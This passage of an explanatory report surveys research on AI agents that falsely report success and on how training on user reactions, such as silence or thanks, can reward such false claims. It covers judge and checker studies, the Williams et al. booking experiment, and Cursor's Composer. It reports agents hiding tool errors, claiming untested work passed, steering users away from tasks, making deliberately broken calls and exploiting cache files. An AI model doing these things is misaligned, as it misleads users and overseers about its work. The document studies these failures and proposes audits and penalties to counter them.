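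Confident closing language contributed to the judges' errors. Advani compared false successes, in which the agent sounded confident, with honest failures, in which it admitted it could not help. The agent had failed in both, so a judge that looked only at the outcome should have rated them about the same. But three of the judges rated the false successes 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed" on a scale from 0 to 1.

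That comparison could partly reflect other differences between the conversations, so a smaller experiment is more convincing. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last message of 50 honest failures as a confident announcement of success, without changing anything the agent had done. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of the 45 cases that had contained an explicit admission of failure. Wording alone can mislead a judge, though in this test it usually didn't. Wording also can't fully explain the judges' errors, because even the best judge did poorly with the final message removed. Such judges would tend to penalize honest failures more than false successes, which matters if a company uses their labels as a reward.

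A much simpler program, a classifier Advani trained on the words and word pairs in the conversations, did better. It scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. If a company had people review the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms. Its score fell to about 0.67 to 0.69 when it was trained on airline conversations and used on retail ones, or the reverse, so a company would need labeled examples from its own service to rely on it.

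People do not necessarily do better than LLM judges. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, had three people rate 150 tau2-bench conversations without knowing the outcomes. The raters considered 40 of the conversations satisfying, but 23 of those (57.5%) had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. A high rating therefore did not indicate whether the agent had done the job. Unlike these raters, a real customer may eventually notice that a refund has not arrived, but a company that asks for a rating at the end of the chat collects it before then.

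Bodhwani and colleagues also tested newer LLM judges, including Claude Opus 4.8. When the judge saw only the conversation and rated how satisfied a customer would feel, it scored 0.49, no better than guessing. When it also saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and had to consider whether the agent had resolved the request within the company's rules, it scored 0.73. Of the conversations this judge accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations.

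The judge with more evidence was clearly more useful, but the gap between 0.73 and Advani's 0.640 probably overstates how much judges have improved. Bodhwani and colleagues asked their judge to tell all failures from successes, including failures that agents admitted, which are easier to recognise. Advani's score covers only failures that agents presented as successes.

### Checking each claim against the work record

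Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checker for coding agents' reports that uses GPT-6 Astra, a recent model. It receives a report and the full record of the conversation and work up to that point, but not the user's later messages. It picks out the checkable claims, looks for evidence in the record, and gives a verdict on each claim. Its instructions reflect the kinds of false claims that users had challenged. For instance, it checks whether a successful test covers everything the agent says it covers.

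For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The table shows how both methods did on the 2,356 claims. The counts in the first three rows were calculated from the published error rates.

| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
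| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 is a score that is high only if a method finds most of the target claims and raises few false alarms. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was about 13 points higher than that of the plain question.

One agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", but its code contained a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the discrepancy, but asking the plain question did not reveal it. FaithDetector could also be too strict. It rejected an agent's statement that installing software had created a file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The researchers had accepted the statement because the installation normally creates that file.

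FaithDetector's 93.06% and Advani's 0.640 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the problem has been solved. The 0.640 is an AUROC, which measures how well a judge ranks whole conversations. The 93.06% is a macro-F1 score for verdicts on single claims, many of which are about something smaller than the success of the task. FaithDetector also used a much stronger model than any of Advani's judges, some of which date from 2024. The studies do not show how much of the difference is due to the model, the instructions or the material.

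They also differ in how they establish the truth. Advani takes the correct answers from a database that the judge cannot query. Yang and colleagues decided which claims were unfaithful from the same kind of record that FaithDetector reads, and left out the claims that the record could not settle. FaithDetector's score therefore shows that it can find contradictions in a record, but not how often it would catch a failure that left no trace there, such as a fix that passes every test and then breaks on a customer's computer.

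A model can misjudge an agent's claims even when it has the record of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, also worked with SWE-chat, and used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the log of an agent's actions supported the agent's claims. A human coder then checked 99 of the verdicts and found no support for 63 of the claims, 37 of which the model had accepted. One claim the coder rejected was "All tests pass"; the agent had searched the test files but never run a test.

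A judge may even find the right answer and then abandon it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge deciding whether an agent had moved some customer data correctly. The judge queried the database and confirmed that the agent had met every requirement. But it had also been told that an expert had found a failure, so it deferred to the expert and wrongly judged the work a failure. This one example suggests that a confident statement can outweigh evidence that a judge has collected itself.

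### What a truthful report can leave out

Users are less able than FaithDetector to detect false reports, because most of them read the agent's report and not the record of its work. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reader can learn from the report alone. They prepared 4,799 questions about the work in 37 coding tasks, such as what had failed, what remained to be done and what risks the agent had found. A language model answered the questions three times, with different material each time.

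| What the model could read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the work | 92.7% |

The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked them. A user could therefore have learned most of the missing information by asking, but would have had to know what to ask about. In one task, the agent discovered that a password change could cause a server error for some users logged in on a second device. Its progress reports did not explain this risk, so a user who read only those would have had no reason to ask about it.

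A report can leave out a risk like this without containing a false sentence, so a checker that looks only for false claims would pass it. A report can also be incomplete when the work succeeded. In 30 of the tasks, hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, and the model still did 34.8 points worse with the final reports than with the full record. Some questions concerned things a user wouldn't need to know, but the gap was about the same when Xu and colleagues looked only at questions that two other models rated as relevant to supervising the agent.

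### Tests in which false reports were less common

Some recent tests have found much lower rates. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave small coding tasks to 14 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, including Claude Code and newer models such as Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Each task had a proper solution and a shortcut that only looked finished, and a hidden check showed which the agent had chosen. In 12 runs each, most combinations never claimed to have finished after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

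Parikh also compared the agents' final messages with the commands they had run, looking for agents that claimed tests had passed without running any, didn't mention a destructive command, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two. Most of the other agents never did.

These results are good evidence that current agents do not routinely fake their way through simple tasks. They are weaker evidence that the behavior is rare, because an agent that took the shortcut 10% of the time would have a 28% chance of never taking it in 12 runs. Both findings can be true of the same agent, because Parikh tested for a few specific kinds of misreporting in short tasks, while Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, often after long and complicated work.

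The kind of task may matter as much as its length. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 handle orders and staffing decisions in business software. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded, though the researchers give no exact rate. They suggest this is partly because the software returns an error when a command is badly formed but not when the agent breaks a company rule. One agent, told to buy only from American suppliers, wrote a program that selected suppliers with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names. Such a program can run without error even when it buys from the wrong companies.

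*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on the harder job of building or improving other agents. It compared each final report with the coding agent's own records, including the feedback the agent had received.

| | Building a new agent | Improving an agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Completion claims that the records contradicted | 6 | 3 |
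| Reports that admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Admissions that the records contradicted | 0 | 0 |

The records contradicted nine of the 61 reports, or about 15%. All nine were among the 40 that claimed completion, so the rate for those was 22.5%. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both practice examples, but it had never run the version it delivered.

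A coding agent could truthfully report excellent results on practice examples and still hand over a product that hardly worked. Wang, Qian and colleagues counted a completion claim as false only if the coding agent's own records contradicted it, not if the product later failed. In 11 of the runs that built a new agent, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the practice examples by the end of development, but those 11 products averaged 9.9 on new examples.

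In a third group of tasks, the coding agents added features to existing agents, and 33 of these attempts produced a modified agent that the researchers could run. In 13 of the 33, the modified agent itself reported results that its logs or files contradicted. One said it had applied a change to the user's files exactly once, when it had not applied the change at all.

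## A booking agent trained on user reactions, and why false success can pay

If a company trains an agent on its users' reactions, false reports of success can earn more reward than honest reports. Whether they do depends on two probabilities about the users.

Suppose an agent has tried to book a flight and failed. The company scores a silent ending as 1 and a session with a reply as 0. If the agent admits the failure, the user leaves silently with probability g, perhaps to book the flight elsewhere, and otherwise writes back. If the agent claims to have booked the flight, the user discovers the error within the observation window with probability d and complains, and otherwise leaves silently. The average rewards are

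honest report = g

false claim = 1 − d

A false claim therefore gets a higher average reward than an honest report whenever 1 − d is greater than g. In the invented count of 1,000 sessions, 30% of users left silently after an honest failure (g = 0.3), and 40% of those who received a false claim noticed it (d = 0.4). The average reward is then 0.6 for a false claim and 0.3 for an honest report.

Both probabilities depend on the task. Users can see at once that a button is in the wrong place, so d is close to 1 and a false claim about it doesn't raise the agent's expected reward. A refund may take five days to reach a bank account, so d is close to 0 with a 24-hour window. An honest report can also get a lower reward because it is more useful. If the agent admits the booking failed and offers a seat on a later flight, it invites a reply, which the company scores as a failure.

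### How training makes false claims more common

In one simple form of training, the company keeps only the sessions that scored 1 and trains the agent to imitate them. Suppose the agent starts by claiming success after 10% of its failures. Out of 1,000 failures, it makes 100 false claims, 60 of which end in silence, and 900 honest reports, 270 of which end in silence. False claims then make up 18% of the failed sessions it learns from (60 of 330), compared with 10% of all its failed sessions.

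If the agent imitates those sessions perfectly and the company repeats the process, the share of false claims rises to 31%, 47%, 64% and 78% over the next four rounds. Each round multiplies the odds of a false claim by (1 − d)/g, which is 2 in this example. Reinforcement learning also tends to increase the share of false claims, because it favours answers that score well.

The process can start only if the agent makes some false claims, which it may do simply by filling in missing information. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents made up a value in at most 1.2% of cases when a tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but withheld the data for lack of permission, they made one up in 30% to 47% of cases, depending on their instructions.

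Because the company selects sessions by how they ended, wording that tends to precede silence becomes more common, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) similarly suggests that agents can come to conceal failures without any explicit goal of deceiving, because their training emphasises answers that look helpful and complete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) also names rewards for apparent completion as a possible reason why current agents oversell unfinished work. Both papers offer these explanations after the fact, and neither establishes that user reactions caused the behaviour.

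### How large a penalty an audit needs

The company can check some silent sessions against the airline's records. Suppose it audits a random share c of them, scoring an honest failure 0 and a false claim −k. The average rewards become

honest report = g(1 − c)

false claim = (1 − d)(1 − c − ck)

With c = 0.2, an honest report earns 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the company withdraws the credit for a false claim but sets no penalty (k = 0), the false claim still earns twice as much, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The two earn the same at k = 2, where the false claim earns 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.24, and with any larger penalty the honest report earns more.

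An audit that covers fewer sessions needs a heavier penalty. The general break-even point is

k = [(1 − c)/c] × [1 − g/(1 − d)]

| Share of silent sessions audited | Break-even penalty with g = 0.3 and d = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2 |
| 10% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 9.5 |
| 1% | 49.5 |

A company could in principle audit very few claims and heavily penalize the false ones it finds, but the agent would then learn from rare, extreme scores. If the company audits 1% of claims, there is a 37% chance that it checks none of a batch of 100 silent false claims, in which case all 100 earn full reward.

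The calculation also assumes that auditors always find the truth. If they catch only half of the false claims they examine and score the rest as successes, the break-even penalty for a 20% audit rises from 2 to 5. This is a realistic worry if the auditor is an LLM judge reading the transcript, given how poorly Advani's judges recognised false successes.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) proves a more general version of this condition. In its system, a second model, the monitor, reads the agent's full record and tries to expose deception, and a verifier checks the monitor's accusations before the agent is penalized. If the verifier is perfect and an honest policy is among the best available, honesty gives the agent a higher expected reward than deception as long as the expected penalty for deception exceeds what the agent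 gains from the evaluator's incomplete view. In the airline example with a 20% audit, that gain is 0.24, and a penalty of 2 makes the expected penalty exactly 0.24 as well.

The result still holds with an imperfect verifier if the verifier's expected score is off, at worst, by less than half the difference between the score for a correct accusation and the score for correctly finding nothing wrong. The remaining penalty must also outweigh the gain. Li and colleagues tested the system on small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and it reduced deception in a role-playing test by 26.0% more than the best alternative. That is encouraging, but the proof is about an idealised game, and a company would still need to know how wrong its verifier can be.

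An accurate check of every session would remove the advantage of a false claim of success, but unless false claims were also penalized, the agent would have no reason to admit failure. The reward in tau2-bench, the customer service test Advani studied, works this way. Among the 1,730 failed conversations, Advani counted 616 false claims of success and 753 honest failures, and the rest were ambiguous. The benchmark scored them all the same, as failures.

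### What changes if the company waits longer

A longer observation window gives users more time to discover a false claim, so it raises d. With g = 0.3, honesty earns more reward than a false claim once d exceeds 0.7. If waiting a week instead of a day raises d from 0.4 to 0.75, a false claim earns only 0.25.

But the extra days also give users who received an honest report more time to come back and ask for another attempt. If g falls to 0.2 as a result, the false claim again earns the higher reward. The company would have to measure both numbers to know whether a longer window helps. A longer window would also miss anyone who complains elsewhere, like the customer who emailed the shop about the headphones.

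In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated buyers, given either straight after the conversation or after the buyer had learned something about how the purchase turned out. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on later ratings told the truth.

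Two hundred people then tried the assistants, half with each. They rated the conversation immediately, and those who had bought something rated it again after learning whether the purchase met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the buyer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
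| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the assistants. The study is good evidence that later feedback can reduce false claims, and real people confirmed the harm. But it probably overstates the benefit of waiting longer to collect ratings, because the researchers told every buyer whether the product met the requirement, and many users of a real agent never find out.

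### Real success, trust and replies that lead somewhere

The calculation starts after the agent has failed, so it leaves out the reward for a real success. In the 1,000-session count, 80% of users left silently after a real success, so a success earns 0.8 on average. A false claim earns 0.6, so an agent that can book the flight still earns more by booking it.

However, the agent's incentive to succeed is weaker than it should be. Turning a failure into a success raises the reward from 0.3 to 0.8 for an agent that reports its failures honestly, but only from 0.6 to 0.8 for one that claims success either way. If training also penalizes extra work, such as using too many steps, the smaller gain may not outweigh the penalty.

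The calculation also leaves out lost trust. A traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket may stop using the agent, or may check every later claim, which would raise d. The company would eventually lose money, but a reward attached to the original session does not include that loss.

Finally, the company scores every user reply as a failure, even when the reply helps the agent finish the task. For example, an honest report of a failed booking might prompt the user to supply a missing passport number, which lets the agent complete the booking. Scoring the task after that exchange would give the agent some credit for its honest report. This change would not help if the agent had no way to recover from the failure.

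### Deceptive inflation

The same problem arises when evaluators explicitly say which result they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback if the evaluators see only part of what the agent did. In this common way of training models, people compare results and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer.

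Their analysis compares two averages. J is the true value of what the agent does, and J_obs is the value that evaluators believe it has, given what they can see. The evaluators may overestimate some results and underestimate others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

An agent shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another agent if evaluators overestimate it more (a higher E⁺) and it also looks better to them (a higher J_obs). The definition does not depend on what the agent intends.

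Lang and colleagues prove that training on such comparisons can go wrong in only two ways. An agent that is best by J_obs but not by J has a higher J_obs and a lower J than a truly best agent that does not look best, so its J_obs − J must be larger. By the equation above, its E⁺ must be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ must be lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call a lower E⁻ *overjustification*, where the agent sacrifices real value to make its good work visible. For example, an agent might fill the screen with detailed logs the user doesn't want, just to prove that it installed a program.

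The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view for the evaluator. It also assumes that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the best policy for them, but wrongly treats the evaluator as having seen everything. Finally, it assumes that evaluators usually choose the result they believe is better, do so more consistently when the difference seems larger, and don't know the agent's policy. Someone who knew exactly how often the agent hid errors could correct for that. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people are less rational than this, but they expect the practical problems to be at least as bad.

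One of the paper's examples resembles the booking agent's choice. An agent has to install graphics software and can add a command that hides error messages. An evaluator who sees no message about the software doesn't know whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one. If the evaluator considers hiding unlikely, the agent learns to hide errors. If the evaluator is suspicious enough, the agent learns to install the software and leave errors visible. In simulations, the agent's behavior switched at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

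Relying on suspicion alone can push an agent towards overjustification. Lang and colleagues also tried correcting the training for what the evaluator could not see. This produced the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary training had failed. In the remaining case, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had used the hiding command, so the evaluator's choices did not give enough information to show that the command was undesirable.

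A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), proposes giving the reward model only what the evaluator saw, at least where hidden information is the only problem. The reward model would then not link a good rating to events the evaluator did not see. The proposal is theoretical, and the company could not use it to check whether the airline has a booking.

The theorem applies only partly to silence. A user who leaves falsely believing that the flight is booked resembles the misled evaluator, but a user who leaves in frustration has judged the agent correctly, and the agent still receives a 1.

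### The 2024 booking experiment

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an agent under conditions much like these. The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is small by 2026 standards, so the experiment is now mainly useful as an early demonstration.

The researchers had another model write the openings of 12,800 conversations about booking flights, hotels, restaurants and events. In each one, the user gave the details, the agent called a booking tool, and the tool returned an error, such as a failed database connection. The user could not see the error. The agent's instructions told it that a user would not know about an error unless the agent mentioned it, and that it should give ticket details only after a successful tool call.

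A second copy of the same model played the user. It rated each of the agent's messages from 1 to 10, and its instructions described a user who doesn't like errors. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the agent with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

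Before training, the agent was almost always honest about the error. Within a few rounds, it began to hide the error, sometimes by telling the user that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York, or to act as if it had never called the tool and ask for more details. Similar harmful behaviour emerged in the larger Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters.

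In some runs, the researchers asked the trained agent to write out a plan before answering. In one plan, for a trip to Bali, the agent wrote that mentioning the error was not helpful and that the answer should make the user more confident about the trip. It then usually left out the error without inventing a booking. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect what produced the answer, but it shows that the agent can give a considerate-sounding reason for hiding an error.

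The training signal was expressed approval rather than silence. This agent would have received no reward if a frustrated user left without responding, whereas a company that rewards silent endings would give it full reward. Users also gave their ratings immediately, before they could have looked for a ticket, so d was effectively zero. The experiment supports the idea that rewards based on a misled user's reaction can teach an agent to make false claims. It provides little evidence about how often this would happen if silence were the reward and the window were a day or a week.

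The setup also favoured deception, because the booking tool failed every time and the agent could never earn a good rating by making a real booking. Williams and colleagues accept that this was unrealistic and say they wanted to show that the behaviour can emerge, not how common it is. They also had no real users, but they cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on human judgments taught models to mislead the people judging them. Cursor has since reported reward gaming in a coding product with real users.

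The behaviour was also hard to find with ordinary tests. The trained models often scored about the same on public tests of flattery and toxic language as they had before training. In a scenario with a therapy chatbot, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, and the model learned to give it to them while treating everyone else appropriately. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss such a small group.

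### Remedies that changed the form of the deception

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But it improved the models' scores on safety tests, so a company might have concluded that it had solved the problem.

They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. None was clearly best. For bookings, GPT-4o-mini could see the failed tool calls, and its instructions described hiding an error as deception.

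The filter could stop the agent from claiming that it had made a booking. But the agent then learned to steer users away from booking at all, and the judge often failed to recognise this as a problem. The audit calculation above leaves out this option because it assumes that the agent either admits failure or claims success. A penalty that applies only to false claims still lets the agent avoid a bad score by being evasive. Auditors would also have to check whether the user knew, at the end, that the booking had failed.

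### Learning from customers who say thank you

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports a more recent test with small Qwen3 models that learned each night from the day's work. A separate model read the simulated users' reactions and chose which attempts the agent should imitate.

In an online shop, the simulated shoppers knew whether they had received the right product, but some were polite about failures. When one agent bought nothing, its shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reading model gave this reaction the top score. Three of five agents learned from one to three such farewells on the first night. By the next day they had mostly stopped buying anything, and their scores fell to 0 to 3 out of 100. Agents trained on the true outcomes reached about 62.

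Kongsilp then built a reading model that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It misread only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. For two weeks, four of five agents now stayed close to those trained on true outcomes. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they had learned from were failures. Kongsilp could not determine why.

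The improved reading model helped little when customers did not know the outcome. In tau2-bench, where the customer cannot see the company's database, 80% of the conversations the model approved had failed. The customers were sincerely grateful, and the model had interpreted their reactions correctly. Over 30 days, the larger agents' success rate on all test tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

Agents trained on true outcomes also declined, to 13%, and with three runs of each kind the difference could be chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, which both groups had practised. Agents trained on customers' reactions ended at 2%, and those trained on true outcomes ended at 35%. Kongsilp measured completed tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about false claims, but they do show that an agent can learn to repeat a failure when customers sincerely thank it.

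The 80% figure may not carry over exactly to real customers, because simulated ones tend to be too agreeable. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found them unusually polite. When the researchers limited expressions such as "please" and "thank you", an agent's measured success rate on 18 tasks fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users flattered the models more than the models flattered them, the reverse of real conversations. Real customers would probably thank a failing agent less often, but they can't see the database either, so a false claim of success could still mislead them.

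## Cursor's Composer: training on live users' behaviour

Williams, Kongsilp and their colleagues trained agents on the reactions of simulated users, whereas Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has trained models on the behaviour of real developers. Cursor has described two ways this training went wrong. SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build in November.

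### Tab: one suggestion, one decision

Cursor first tried this kind of training on Tab, a model that predicts a developer's next edit as they type. Developers press the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a lot of data on which suggestions people accept.

They give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

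0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, and otherwise to show nothing. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that increase is relative and the number of requests stayed the same, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

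Accepting a one-line Tab suggestion is a much clearer signal than the end of an agent session. The developer can see the whole suggestion, judges nothing else, and decides within seconds. An agent session may contain dozens of edits and commands, many of which the user never looks at. The agent also describes its own work, which can influence the user's verdict, whereas Tab shows only code.

Even so, developers may accept a flawed suggestion because editing it is too much trouble, as a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, pointed out. A model trained on acceptances could then learn to write code that is just good enough that people don't bother fixing it.

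### A new version about every five hours

Composer is a model that Cursor built to run its agent. Cursor trains such models mainly in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a developer's computer fairly well but not the developer. To avoid having to simulate people, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described in March 2026 how Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions ("RL" is reinforcement learning). The process has five steps:

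1. Cursor gives users the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model, through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.
2. It collects billions of tokens from their sessions and turns their responses into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
4. It runs the new version through its own tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its engineers' coding sessions.
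5. If the tests show no significant decline, it releases the new version and starts again.

A full cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because this kind of training works best with data from the version of the model that Cursor is training. Users' reactions to an older version may concern mistakes the current one no longer makes. Even with fresh data, the reward is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of sessions to make progress.

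Jackson and colleagues do not publish the reward formula, though they say that part of it depends on the agent's edits. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, give more detail about how Cursor compares versions of its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Cursor tracks how much of the agent's code remains in the project after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read the user's reply to the agent's first output. It treats a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and a user pasting in a stack trace, the record a program prints when it crashes, as a sign of failure.

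These measures closely resemble the ones Cursor has reported for Composer, though Heule and Katz do not say that Cursor trains on these. A developer who believes an agent's false report that a task is finished, and moves on to the next feature, would count as satisfied.

### What the experiments showed

Cursor tested the training on Composer 1.5 in controlled experiments, or A/B tests.

| Measure | Change |
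|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the code base | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (the delay before a response) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the direction Cursor wanted, but the first two are small. If they are relative changes, and 60% of edits had persisted before, for example, about 61.4% would have persisted afterwards. Jackson and colleagues give no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error. The shorter delay may also have affected the other two results, since Intercom found that a change in speed alone can alter how users react.

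Another weakness of the persistence figure is that it covers only the edits an agent makes. Suppose an agent makes one edit for each of 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones. Developers keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the hard ones, or 70 of 100. If the agent stops editing on half of the hard requests, developers keep 62 of 80 edits. The persistence rate rises from 70% to 77.5%, although developers end up with eight fewer useful edits. Composer learned to avoid edits in a similar way, and it also learned a cruder way to escape a bad score.

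### Broken tool calls on hard tasks

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured instructions to do things like read a file or run a command. If the agent gets the format wrong, the software can't carry out the instruction. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data, so Composer never received a negative reward for them. As a result, it learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

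Jackson and colleagues don't explain the mechanism in detail, but this can happen even if training never rewards a broken call. Suppose that on one kind of hard task the agent makes a valid attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. Most valid attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. Broken calls then become more likely, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. If the odds of a valid attempt halve four times, the share of broken calls rises from 5% to 46%. On easy tasks, valid attempts usually succeed, so training makes them more common and broken calls stay rare. The agent doesn't need a plan to behave this way, even though it appears to be sabotaging itself strategically.

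Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure −1, so an attempt with probability p of success scores 2p − 1 on average. If a broken call effectively scores 0, it scores higher than a real attempt whenever p is below 0.5. Scoring broken calls −1 makes a real attempt with any chance of success the better option.

### Questions instead of edits

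The second problem, which was harder to fix, was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing falls steeply if nobody intervenes. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the agent's behaviour.

A broken tool call is always a mistake, but a clarifying question can be the best response to a vague request. If Cursor penalised every question, it would encourage the agent to guess, as Intercom's billing can. Cursor's reward instead encouraged the agent to avoid editing. Jackson and colleagues say this incentive never reversed, however far editing fell, because of a quirk in the formula. They don't describe the quirk or publish the corrected formula.

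Separate tests are one way to detect both kinds of error. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, lists one evaluation of how the model handles ambiguous requests and another of whether it avoids editing when the user has only asked a question.

In both failures, Composer learned to produce an outcome that Cursor had left unlabelled. An unlabelled outcome works much like a score of 0, so training favours it when the alternatives are likely to score below 0. Tab's reward has the same structure, but Cursor deliberately chose a score of 0 for showing nothing. A developer loses little when Tab makes no suggestion, whereas one who asks Composer for a repair and gets an unnecessary question still has a broken program.

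A company that leaves silent sessions out of training as a precaution, instead of counting them as successes, could have the same problem. In the booking example, 70% of users wrote back after an honest report of failure and 40% after a false claim of success. If each reply scores −1 and silence effectively scores 0, an honest report averages −0.7 and a false claim −0.4, so the false claim still scores higher, under the same condition as before. Leaving out silent sessions therefore doesn't remove the incentive to claim success falsely, and the company would still need to find out what happened in some of them.

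### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live users carries a greater risk of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Every step between a user's action and the final score may contain a loophole. But they argue that a model is less likely to get away with cheating. Real users object when they can't get something done, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report, whereas in a simulation the model just gets a higher score.

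This is a good argument about errors that users notice in time. Composer currently receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In that time, a developer will probably find a button that doesn't work or a program that won't start, but is much less likely to find a security hole. SWE-chat's scan showed that developers also commit code with security holes. Another commenter on Hacker News suggested following code through review and into use, and checking whether it was still running two months later.

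Cursor's own examples give the argument only limited support. Broken tool calls and needless questions probably annoyed users, but the reward did not reflect that annoyance well enough to stop either behaviour. Cursor discovered the second problem through monitoring and had to change the reward. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, which it did not do in either case.

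Monitoring can also expose cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. Once, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. Another time, it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor discovered both with monitoring tools that use agents. A company can therefore detect some cheating without real users, although they can provide additional evidence of it.

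Users' reactions are even less likely to expose an agent's false claim that it has finished a task than to expose a broken tool call. Jackson and colleagues report no case in which Composer learned to make such false claims. But they also don't describe comparing its messages with its work, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it never happened.

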